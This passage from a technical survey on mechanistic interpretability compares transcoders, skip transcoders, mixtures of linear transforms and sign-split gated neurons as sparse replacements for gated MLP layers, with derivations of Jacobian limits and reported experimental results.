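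Dunefsky and colleagues extended the transcoder's fixed links to paths through attention. They treat each head's attention scores as given, so a head's contribution from an earlier token to a later latent is the score times a fixed linear function of the earlier token's residual stream. To find a circuit, they start from one latent, keep the few earlier latents and heads that contribute most to it, do the same for each of those, and merge the strongest paths.

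They tried this on latents in GPT-2 small without looking at the text that activated them. For latent 355 in layer 8, the strongest paths led back to a semicolon on the current token and, on earlier tokens, to a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the latent fires on semicolons inside citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

To compare transcoders with SAEs, Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random latents of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. They also trained both kinds of dictionary at several sparsity levels on all three models and measured the language model's loss with each one in place. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size, but they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders only, which may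 have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

Their study of the "greater-than" behaviour is less favourable to transcoders. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on years after 37, and the MLP in layer 10 matters for this. When they kept only the layer's most variable units, transcoder latents did better than an equal number of neurons as long as fewer than 24 were kept. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th latent, which raised all the year tokens by about the same amount. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the real layer.

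All three models are ungated, so none of this is direct evidence about gated layers. When Lieberum and colleagues repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, which has gated layers, plain transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did.

### A linear path beside the latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did test gated models, with a modified transcoder. Their skip transcoder adds a linear map from the layer's input to its output:

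$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They initialized $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ to zero and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the average MLP output, so training begins from a constant function. The loss is the plain squared error of the predicted output. They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, an ungated model, and SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B.

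*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) summarises the results, reporting that both plain and skip transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs, and adding the linear skip path fixed this without lowering the scores. When a skip transcoder beats an SAE on Llama, whose MLP layers are gated, that is evidence for the sparse transcoder and the linear path together. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the linear path would also require plain transcoders trained on the same layers.

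Algebra gives some idea of what the path can contribute. Write a bilinear neuron's two values as averages plus deviations, $g = \bar g + \tilde g$ and $u = \bar u + \tilde u$. Then

$$g u = \bar g\,\bar u + \bar g\,\tilde u + \bar u\,\tilde g + \tilde g\,\tilde u$$

The bias supplies the constant, and the linear path can supply the next two terms. This leaves the latents to approximate the last term, the product of the two deviations. If the inputs are Gaussian, no linear function of them predicts any of that term's variation.

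Suppose $u$ averages zero and is independent of $g$. The linear path then recovers a share

$$\frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2 + \text{Var}(g)}$$

of the neuron's variance. A gate that averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 90%. A gate that averages zero gives nothing.

With the activation function put back, $\sigma(g)$ replaces $g$ in this formula. If a gate is either shut or open at one fixed level, the share of the neuron's variance that the linear path recovers is exactly the fraction of tokens on which the gate is open. A gate open on 5% of tokens gives 5%. The linear path is therefore most useful for neurons whose gates hardly vary, and it contributes little for neurons that act as switches. Pairs of latents copy the switch-like neurons well, which is a good argument for using both.

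With a skip path, the connections between latents in different layers are still the same for every input. An earlier latent with decoder $d_i$ reaches a later latent with encoder $e_j$ through an intermediate layer's skip path with strength $e_j^{\top} W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i$, which depends only on weights. But L0 doesn't include the skip path, although it acts on every token. In Gemma 2 2B it is a dense 2,304 by 2,304 matrix per layer, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it for later. At the same L0, a skip transcoder therefore has more unexplained computation than a plain one.

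### Replacing every layer at once

A single transcoder can be fairly inaccurate without harming the model's predictions much. Replacing all the MLP layers together is a harder test, because errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran this test on an 18-layer research model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for that layer and every later one. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which swaps every MLP output for its reconstruction, from a local replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back in to preserve the original outputs on the prompt under study.

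With the full replacement and 10 million latents, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so easy continuations don't inflate the figure. The normalised reconstruction error averaged about 11.5% across layers, with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a dictionary of 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

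Transcoders improved as their dictionaries grew, which supports the view. For the 18-layer model, the error fell at a roughly constant number of active latents, and automated interpretability scores rose. For Haiku, the error and the number of active latents both fell. The larger dictionaries also trained for more steps, so width alone may not explain the improvement. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on every metric, and both did much better than keeping only strongly activated neurons. On the gated Gemma 3 4B, however, the pruned neurons of Shabalin and Piotrowski had better KL than transcoders.

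These figures are weaker evidence about Llama and Gemma than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues derive the parallelogram constraint for their models' neurons as well as for the latents, because both apply a nonlinearity to a sum of inputs. That is true of ungated neurons, but a gated neuron can violate the constraint, as the one that checks whether $p$ and $q$ are equal does. The 50% match therefore shows that sparse latents can stand in for a stack of ungated layers about half the time on uncertain predictions. Some of the public transcoders for gated models, including the set for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, are per-layer transcoders, which did worse in this comparison.

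Fixed links also turned out to be harder to use than one would expect from the formula. Millions of latents share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero link, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. When they listed the strongest links of a latent that promotes names of games, many of the partners had no clear relation to games. Some strongly linked pairs never fire together on real text, so their links never have any effect. Multiplying each link by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents fire together made the list much more sensible, but the result then depends on data, while the fixed links were supposed to be read from the weights alone.

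Restricting the analysis to latents active on one kind of text also works. Among latents active on two-digit addition problems, most links made sense, and latents for particular operands connected to latents for sums in the expected way. The links are the same for every input, but finding the ones that matter still requires running the model on text.

### A layer whose true answer is known

Nobody knows which sparse features a transcoder should find in an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by using a model with sparse computation built in. The five-layer model of simple children's stories has 8,192 neurons per layer, and each layer keeps only the eight largest activations on a token. Its loss is about the same as a dense model's with 1,024 neurons per layer, so eight active units per layer are enough for this kind of text.

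An SAE and a transcoder, both trained on the middle layer, each had 8,192 latents with eight active, the same as the layer itself. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The cosine similarity between each true neuron's output direction and the closest decoder direction averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with four or sixteen active latents and with other sparsity methods.

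This is the best evidence that predicting a layer's output from its input teaches a dictionary more about the layer than reconstructing the output does. It isn't evidence about gated layers. The layer computes

$$V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

which has one projection per neuron and is a transcoder in all but name. Some setting of the transcoder's weights copies it with zero error. For a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer no such setting exists in general, and how close the best one comes depends on how the gates behave on real text.

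The experiment provides a baseline because training stopped at 1% error and a similarity of 0.709 even though an exact solution existed. A transcoder can therefore fit accurately with latents that only partly match the real units. Some of the error in transcoders trained on gated models must also come from training, and would remain without gating.

*Sparse Transformer* also lends some support to the idea that a real, dense layer is a compressed version of a wider sparse one. A dense layer with 1,024 neurons, trained to imitate the sparse layer, reached an error of 0.078, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns, much like the confusing neurons that researchers find in ordinary models. The experiment shows that compression can produce such neurons, but not that the neurons in Llama or Gemma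 arose this way.

### How much the size of an activation matters

If features were truly on/off, restricting each latent's activation to 0 or 1 would lose nothing. Quirke and colleagues tested this by training skip transcoders in which every latent that survives TopK has its activation set to exactly 1, and comparing them with ordinary ones. They used SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, which follow the Llama design and have SwiGLU layers, so the test applies directly to gated models.

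They tried removing the distinction between strong and weak activations because it might stop a latent from mixing unrelated kinds of text. In an ordinary transcoder for the 135M model, one latent fired inside Python docstrings when its activation was in the top 70% of its range, and in all sorts of unrelated text when its activation was lower.

It raised the language model's loss instead. The binary latents had better interpretability scores on average, but some fired on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and these scored fairly low. No latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent's score in the smaller model by how often the latent fires, the binary version's advantage disappeared and often reversed. In the 1.7B model the binary latents still scored better after weighting, but that was a single run.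 Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in the weak activations had moved into the frequent latents, and they don't recommend binary transcoders for most purposes.

So the simplest version of the on/off picture is wrong for these models, but a weaker version holds. When a gate works as a switch, two latents copy the neuron exactly, but the active latent has to pass along the size of $u$, which varies continuously. Making the latents binary would therefore break the copy, even though the gate itself is perfectly on/off. The result does rule out a transcoder of ordinary width that stores one fixed output per kind of input. Quirke and colleagues note that a wide enough dictionary could always give every input in the data its own latent, which would reconstruct perfectly and explain nothing. A fall in error as dictionaries grow is therefore encouraging only while the latents stay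 general.

### Whether interpretable latents capture the layer

The most serious weakness of this case is that it relies on automated interpretability scores. To produce a score, a language model reads text on which a latent fires, writes a description of what activates it, and uses the description to guess where else it fires. The scores depend only on the encoder, so replacing every decoder direction with a random vector would leave them unchanged while making the transcoder's output useless.

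Because Dunefsky and colleagues were aware of the dependence, their blind comparison used an SAE trained on the MLP's input. Although that SAE had no access to the layer's computation, 38 of its 50 sampled latents were interpretable, compared with 41 for the transcoder. A sparse dictionary can therefore score well on interpretability by describing the text well, regardless of what the layer computes.

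To test whether a latent's score is related to its effect on the loss, Quirke and colleagues sorted the latents of one binary transcoder by score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. Almost every group had nearly the same effect on the loss. Only two groups, both with very high scores, had a larger effect. Another latent had perfect scores and a description about the verb "search", but they found several uses of the word on which it didn't fire.

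Defenders can reply that interpretability scores should be read together with reconstruction error and the loss with the transcoder in place. The scores measure whether a person can understand the parts, the other two measure the fit to the layer, and a good transcoder needs both. An SAE on the MLP's output may have equally clear latents, but it doesn't explain how the layer computes them. Ameisen and colleagues treat the transcoder as a source of hypotheses. They include the reconstruction error explicitly in each circuit, and they check the important steps by changing latents in the original model and measuring the effects. Across pairs of latents, the influence their method predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent.

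This is a good reply for someone who wants to know which latents mattered on a given prompt, but a weaker one for someone who wants to predict what the layer would do if its input changed. When Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries matched the original model's effect sizes less closely, even though they reconstruct better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that part of the discrepancy comes from holding normalisation fixed in the replacement, which would make that part a fault of the procedure and not of the latents.

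A cross-layer dictionary can also match the model's behaviour while computing it differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained such dictionaries on a small Boolean model with a known mechanism and found that they could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual sparsity penalties can reward this because a shortcut needs fewer active latents. Per-layer transcoders at least model each layer separately. But in a gated layer, $g$ changes how strongly the output responds to $u$, and neither a low reconstruction error nor a high interpretability score directly tests whether a transcoder reproduces this effect.

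## The case that a latent with one fixed output direction is the wrong form

Whenever a transcoder latent fires, it pushes the layer's output along the same vector, and it responds to a small change in the input at the same rate. The input-independent links between latents depend on these fixed responses. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argued that the fixed responses also make transcoders inefficient and less faithful to the layers they replace. They say transcoders "shatter" a computation into very many narrow pieces, and they connect this with two known faults of sparse dictionaries. In feature splitting, one general latent breaks up into several narrow ones as the dictionary grows. In absorption, a general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a narrow latent has taken them over.

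### A latent for 6 + 9

Their example is addition. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59, the latents for operands ending in 6 and in 9 fed lookup-table latents that fire only on that combination and push the answer towards numbers ending in 5. Other latents estimated the rough size of the sum, and together the two gave 95. Steering the 6 + 9 latents negatively spread the model's answers over a range of five. Doing the same to the latents for a final 6 changed the answer to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

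The transcoder needs a table because of the parallelogram constraint. A latent that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single latent can fire for exactly the pairs that sum to 5. Covering every pair of final digits takes 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the operands doesn't matter.

A layer that can multiply doesn't need the table. Place each digit $n$ on a circle at an angle of $36n$ degrees and represent it by its cosine and sine. For two digits at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

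$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The digits 6 and 9 sit at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 sits. The same four products handle all 100 pairs of digits. Eight SwiGLU or GeGLU neurons compute these products exactly, two per product. Both SiLU and GELU satisfy $\sigma(g) - \sigma(-g) = g$, so two neurons with opposite gates and opposite output directions sum to $g \cdot u$.

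Lindsey and colleagues point to other work suggesting that transformers do store numbers in a geometric structure of this kind. They accept that the table is accurate in some sense, but object that it misses the structure and is inefficient. They expect that a transcoder would need an astronomical number of latents, and many more parameters than the model itself, to capture everything the model computes this way.

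But there is a counterexample in Llama 3.1 8B, a gated model. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in the model to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, which respond periodically to the operands. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for these neurons in three of its public transcoders and found that most of the latents that write to the relevant part of the output were copies of them. Only the copies had strong effects, and removing their contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder can also represent addition by copying the periodic neurons, and how much it relies on a digit table may depend on the model and on training.

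### How a gated layer responds to small changes

Addition is one case. The general argument compares derivatives. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of its first derivatives, in which each entry gives the change in one output coordinate per unit change in one input coordinate. Write $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ for a gated neuron's rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. By the product rule, the gradient of its activation $a = \sigma(g)\,u$ is

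$$\nabla a = \sigma'(g)\,u\;w_{\text{gate}} + \sigma(g)\;w_{\text{up}}$$

Stacking the neurons, with $g$ and $u$ now standing for the whole vectors of gate and up values, gives the layer's Jacobian:

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{diag}(\sigma'(g) \odot u)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \text{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\right]$$

When a neuron's gate is well open, $\sigma'(g)$ is about 1 and $\sigma(g)$ is about $g$, so the neuron's sensitivity to its gate direction is about $u$ and its sensitivity to its up direction is about $g$. Both sensitivities change continuously with the input, even while the same gates stay open.

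For a transcoder, let $A(x)$ be the set of latents active on input $x$. A latent contributes its decoder direction $d_i$ times its encoder direction $e_i$ while it is on and nothing while it is off, so

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\,e_i^{\top}$$

Each term has rank one, so it depends on a single input direction and changes the output along a single direction. The sum therefore has rank at most L0, the number of active latents, and it doesn't change with the input while the same latents stay active.

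A sparse ReLU transcoder's Jacobian is constant while the same latents stay active, and its rank is at most the number of active latents. Only the constancy is a mismatch specific to gating. An ungated layer has the Jacobian $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{diag}(\phi'(W_{\text{in}}x))\,W_{\text{in}}$, which is also constant while the same neurons stay on if $\phi$ is a ReLU. The limit on rank is a mismatch with or without gates, because a dense layer usually has many more active neurons than the transcoder has active latents. A skip transcoder adds the fixed matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ to its Jacobian, which removes the limit on rank but doesn't make the Jacobian vary any more with the input.

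How much the limit on rank costs depends on the layer. Researchers compare two Jacobians by their alignment, which is the cosine similarity of the two matrices treated as long lists of numbers. If the layer's Jacobian has singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \cdots$ (the strengths of its independent input-output channels), then no matrix of rank L0 can have an alignment with it above

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le L0} s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

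The sparser Gemma 3 4B transcoder has 47 active latents, and the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. If all 2,560 singular values were equal, the ceiling on alignment would be 0.14. If they fell off as $1/i$, it would be 0.99, and the limit on rank would hardly matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for this transcoder, which is below the ceiling they calculated, so rank isn't the only thing limiting it.

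### Two neurons with a perfect fit and the wrong response

A transcoder can reconstruct a gated layer perfectly on its training tokens and still get the derivative wrong. Suppose the input has three features, $c$, $d$ and $v$. One neuron has $c$ as its gate value and $v$ as its up value, and writes to the first output coordinate. The other has $d$ as its gate value and $v$ as its up value, and writes to the second. With open ReLU gates, the output and the Jacobian are

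$$(c\,v,\; d\,v), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} v & 0 & c \\ 0 & v & d \end{pmatrix}$$

Training sees two tokens. Token A has $(c, d, v) = (2, 1, 3)$ and output $(6, 3)$. Token B has $(1, 2, 3)$ and output $(3, 6)$. Now take a transcoder with two latents, which also write to the first and second coordinates:

$$\text{ReLU}(3c + k(v-3)), \qquad \text{ReLU}(3d + k(v-3))$$

Both latents are on for both tokens, and the outputs are exactly right whatever the number $k$ is, because $v - 3$ is zero. With $k = 0$, the transcoder doesn't read $v$ at all. Its mistake only shows when someone raises $v$ from 3 to 4:

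| | Output on token A | Output on token B |
|---|---|---|
| Real layer | (8, 4) | (4, 8) |
| Transcoder, $k = 0$ | (6, 3) | (3, 6) |
| Transcoder, $k = 1.5$ | (7.5, 4.5) | (4.5, 7.5) |

The same change in $v$ moves the real layer's output by $(2, 1)$ on token A and by $(1, 2)$ on token B. The direction of the move depends on $c$ and $d$. The transcoder's output moves by $(k, k)$ on both tokens. No value of $k$ is right on either token, and the best compromise is $k = 1.5$.

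Training tokens on which $v$ varied would expose the error. The transcoder could then reduce it by adding latents, such as one for $v$ in token A's context with decoder $(2, 1)$ and another for $v$ in token B's context with decoder $(1, 2)$. With many contexts, a single feature would need many such latents. In a gated layer, this would be a direct cause of the shattering that Lindsey and colleagues describe.

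Alignment can also be high when the approximation is poor. In this example it is 0.99 for $k = 1.5$ and still 0.88 for $k = 0$, where the transcoder ignores one factor of both products.

### Replacing latents with small linear maps

To test whether the form of the latent is to blame, Lindsey and colleagues trained a different replacement on the same task. Their mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) computes

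$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\;U_t V_t\,x$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and $\phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)$ corresponds to a latent's activation, which is zero for most $t$ on any given token. An active unit applies the low-rank matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input and adds the result, so its output direction depends on the input instead of being fixed.

If $\phi$ is a ReLU, $b_t$ is zero and $U_t V_t$ has rank one, the unit is a ReGLU neuron, with $e_t \cdot x$ as its gate value. Two such units would reproduce the two-neuron layer above exactly, including its derivative. A unit of higher rank also raises the limit on the rank of the Jacobian. The mixture removes both of the transcoder's limitations at once, so a better fit doesn't show which one caused the transcoder's larger error.

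On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters at several scales, doubling both the parameters and the training steps from one scale to the next. At any given L0, the mixtures had much lower reconstruction error. The smallest mixtures did better on error and L0 together than transcoders with 32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps, or 1,024 times the compute. Transcoder performance seemed to be levelling off at the largest size, about 10 million latents, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning might explain that.

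This is a large gap, but some of it comes from the transforms being bigger than latents, so equal L0 doesn't mean equal complexity. The transforms ranged from rank 32 to rank 512, with twice as many transforms each time the rank halved. The average rank is therefore about 83, and the average transform has roughly as many parameters as 83 transcoder latents. High-rank transforms also fired more often than low-rank ones, so the typical active transform was larger still. A mixture with 50 active transforms therefore does far more computation per token than a transcoder with 50 active latents, and someone interpreting it has more to explain.

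The derivative results came from another model, the 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied. Mixtures had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders at the same L0. The mixtures' alignment stayed fairly stable with scale, while the transcoders' alignment got worse as they grew.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mixtures' advantage to the limit on rank. That limit can't explain the decline, because at a fixed L0 it is the same for narrow and wide transcoders. Wider transcoders must be using their extra latents in a way that improves reconstruction but makes the derivative less accurate. Latents that each fire on a narrow set of inputs, like entries in a lookup table, would have this effect.

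### The same gain without gates

These results are evidence about gating only if Haiku and the 18-layer model have gated MLP layers, and the neurons that Ameisen and colleagues describe appear to be ungated. If so, the 6 + 9 latents and the mixture results both come from ungated layers. The mixtures' advantage would then come from rank and the size of the units, and would not be evidence about products.

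Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, note that with $K$ active latents a transcoder's output always lies in a $K$-dimensional subspace, apart from the bias. Their replacement, the mixture of decoders, also activates only a few units per token, but each unit is a large linear map. They trained it, along with transcoders and skip transcoders for comparison, on GPT-2 (124 million parameters), two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B, the only one of the four with gated layers. They matched parameter counts closely. On Llama, the transcoder had 98,304 latents and the mixture had 86,015 maps, with 604 million parameters each, and the skip transcoder had 10 million more.

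The mixture of decoders kept the model's loss lower than both kinds of transcoder did, on all four models at every sparsity level. Its reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. Individual units of the mixture also did about as well as transcoder latents at detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering the model's text.

Its advantage on the three ungated models shows that transcoders can be improved even where there are no products to approximate. An advantage measured on Llama alone could easily have been misread as an effect of gating. Isolating that effect would require showing that the advantage is larger on gated layers than on otherwise similar ungated ones. These results can't settle the question because Llama differs from the other three models in size, training data and width.

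The mixture of decoders also has a large dense part, which makes its low error less impressive as an explanation. Its output can be written as

$$(C^{\top} a) \odot (D^{\top} z)$$

where $a$ holds the few active coefficients and $z$ is a dense hidden layer of the same size and type as the original, including the gates for Llama. Suppose one coefficient is always 1 and its row of $C$ is all ones, with every other coefficient at zero. The formula then reduces to $D^{\top} z$, which can be an exact copy of the original MLP layer with an L0 of 1 and nothing explained.

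Training moved the mixtures partly in this direction, since they learned a shared unit that applies a common transformation to every token. Their loss also stayed about the same at every sparsity level, as one would expect if the dense hidden layer accounted for much of their accuracy. But Oldfield and colleagues also trained mixtures without a shared unit, and these performed only slightly worse, so the copy doesn't fully explain the results.

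The mixture of transforms has no dense hidden layer of this kind. It is the better test of the argument because its parts are closer to being interpretable one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues haven't compared the two designs directly.

### What a transform means

The condition that switches a transform on is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder latent. Lindsey and colleagues found a high-rank transform that fires on full stops and another that fires on Spanish text. A transform's effect is much harder to describe, because it has no single output direction.

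Their approach is to train SAEs on the residual stream before and after the layer and ask which latents a transform connects. If an earlier SAE latent has decoder $d_s$ and a later one has encoder $e_r$, the link through transform $t$ is

$$e_r^{\top}\,U_t V_t\,d_s$$

This number depends only on the weights, like a link between transcoder latents, but each pair of SAE latents has a separate number for every transform. The effective link between the pair therefore depends on which transforms are on and how strongly. Lindsey and colleagues listed the strongest links for each transform and found them hard to interpret. They suspect the cause is the same interference that obscures the raw links between transcoder latents.

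They had more success tracing one prompt at a time and labelling each connection with the transforms that carried it, but many connections ran through transforms that fire on common words such as "is". Others seemed redundant, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" latent to a "Paris" latent. They call the method preliminary and say it needs more work before anyone can conclude that it is strictly better than transcoders. A researcher who adopts it now gives up the transcoder's input-independent links.

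### A transcoder that memorises instead of computing

Some of the unfaithfulness may come from training and not from the form of the latents. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example at Anthropic in which the right answer was available to the transcoder and training chose another one. The layer takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which two ReLU neurons per coordinate compute exactly:

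$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder has the same form as this layer. Trained on inputs with a few random nonzero coordinates, it recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then set about 5% of the training inputs to the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The layer doesn't treat $p$ specially, but the transcoder developed a latent that detects $p$ and outputs $p$, and the latents for the first three coordinates shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$.

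Suppose the memorising latent is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ with decoder $p$. On $p$ it equals 1 and the transcoder's output is exact, with one active latent in place of three. If $x_1$ drops to 0.9, the real layer outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$ in the first three coordinates, while the transcoder outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Each of these outputs depends only on its own input in the real layer but on all three inputs in the transcoder, and the alignment of the two Jacobians at $p$ is only 0.58.

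The sparsity penalty encourages this, because memorising a common input reduces the number of active latents. When Olah varied the frequency of $p$ and the strength of the penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Real training text contains many repeated phrases, so the conditions for memorisation exist in practice. But the language model may well have memorised some of those phrases itself, in which case a latent for the phrase is faithful.

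Olah's remedy keeps the ordinary transcoder and adds a term to its training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x) \rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Computing it in full would take a great deal of computation, but comparing how the two Jacobians act on random vectors gives the right value on average with much less. In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three affected coordinates remained slightly off. A transcoder can also reduce the extra term artificially by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases, which alter the derivative while barely activating. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents makes this harder.

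Olah also doubts that a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features, switching it on gives the Jacobian one large singular value for the feature and perhaps nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. The small ones are a side effect of superposition, and a good explanation might leave them out. So a moderate alignment score is hard to interpret, for mixtures as well as transcoders. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary and its claims as low-confidence.

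This remedy is limited for gated layers. In the absolute-value example, a transcoder with the correct Jacobian exists, so training with the extra loss term can find it. In the two-neuron example, the extra term would lead to $k = 1.5$, which leaves the response to $v$ wrong by 0.5 in each output coordinate on both tokens. Reducing that error further would require either more latents for particular contexts or units whose response can vary with the input, as a gated neuron's does.

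## The case that gated neurons, split by sign, are already the right units

The neurons in a gated layer are already units whose response varies with the input. Researchers moved away from neurons because a typical one fires on many unrelated kinds of text, and because nearly all of them have some nonzero activation on every token. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue for going back to neurons, but they treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units and keep only the few dozen strongest units on each token.

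### Why a strongly active neuron has one input direction

A gated neuron takes two projections of its input, so it doesn't obviously have an encoder direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that it has one whenever its activation is large, which nearly always means that the gate is open and $u$ is strongly positive or strongly negative.

When the gate is well open, the gradient of the activation is close to $u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$. The gradient points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is about equal to $g$, and along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ if $u$ is about $-g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders. The matching decoders are the neuron's output direction $w$ and $-w$. They checked the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers and found that it roughly agreed with the average gradient direction at high activation.

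The argument needs $g$ and $|u|$ to be comparable. Suppose the two rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the input's projection onto their plane has length $r$. The product $g \cdot u$ is largest when $g = u$, at $0.5r^2$, and drops to $0.3r^2$ when $g = 3u$. The strongest activations therefore tend to come from inputs where $g$ and $|u|$ are similar. Even at $g = 3$ and $u = 1$, the gradient has a cosine of 0.89 with $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and the cosine can't fall below 0.71 while both values are positive.

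The gradient's direction is nearly constant, but its length, $\sqrt{g^2 + u^2}$, doubles when $g$ and $u$ both double. Half of a gated neuron therefore has a fixed output direction and an almost fixed input direction, like a transcoder latent, but it keeps the curvature that a ReLU latent lacks. The drawback is that the link between two neurons varies with the input, because the later neuron's sensitivity depends on its current $g$ and $u$.

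The angle between a neuron's two rows affects how evenly it can use its two signs. If both rows have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, the product of their dot products with an input of length 1 can range from $-(1-c)/2$ to $(1+c)/2$. These limits are equal in size when the rows are perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, measured this angle in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, and found that most neurons have nearly perpendicular rows.

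They also suggest why, and call the mechanism double checking. Suppose a neuron's two rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the model represents a concept by the direction $(1,1)$. The rows are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, so both detect it. The neuron is strongly positive only where both projections are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. If both rows were $(1,0)$, it would be on in half of the plane. In this example $(1,1)$ is also the sum of the two rows, so the concept's direction is the neuron's positive effective encoder.

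### What the neuron writes back

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by the cosines of the output direction with the gate row and the up row, treating a cosine as zero if its absolute value is below 0.5. The sign of the gate row's cosine doesn't affect the classification, because flipping the signs of both the up row and the output direction reverses that sign without changing the neuron.

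| Type | Up row and output | Gate row and output | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Same direction | Parallel | Strengthens the direction it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Parallel | Weakens the direction it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Perpendicular | Strengthens one direction if another is present |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Perpendicular | Weakens one direction if another is present |
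| Proportional change | Perpendicular | Parallel | Adds or removes the gate's direction in proportion to $u$ |
| Orthogonal output | Perpendicular | Perpendicular | Writes a direction it doesn't read |

In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons belong to one of the first five types, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's up row and its output is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers, so late neurons tend to weaken what they detect.

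Whether splitting by sign separates different operations depends on the type of neuron. The two halves of a conditional enrichment neuron perform the same operation, since the positive half adds more of a direction $v$ when $v$ is present, and the negative half adds more of $-v$ when $-v$ is present. In one proportional change neuron in OLMo-7B, the halves have opposite effects. When the residual stream doesn't yet point towards the word "when", the neuron promotes that word through negative activations if the context is about time, and suppresses it through positive ones otherwise. Treating the halves as separate units is natural for this neuron, but it hides the fact that one quantity controls both.

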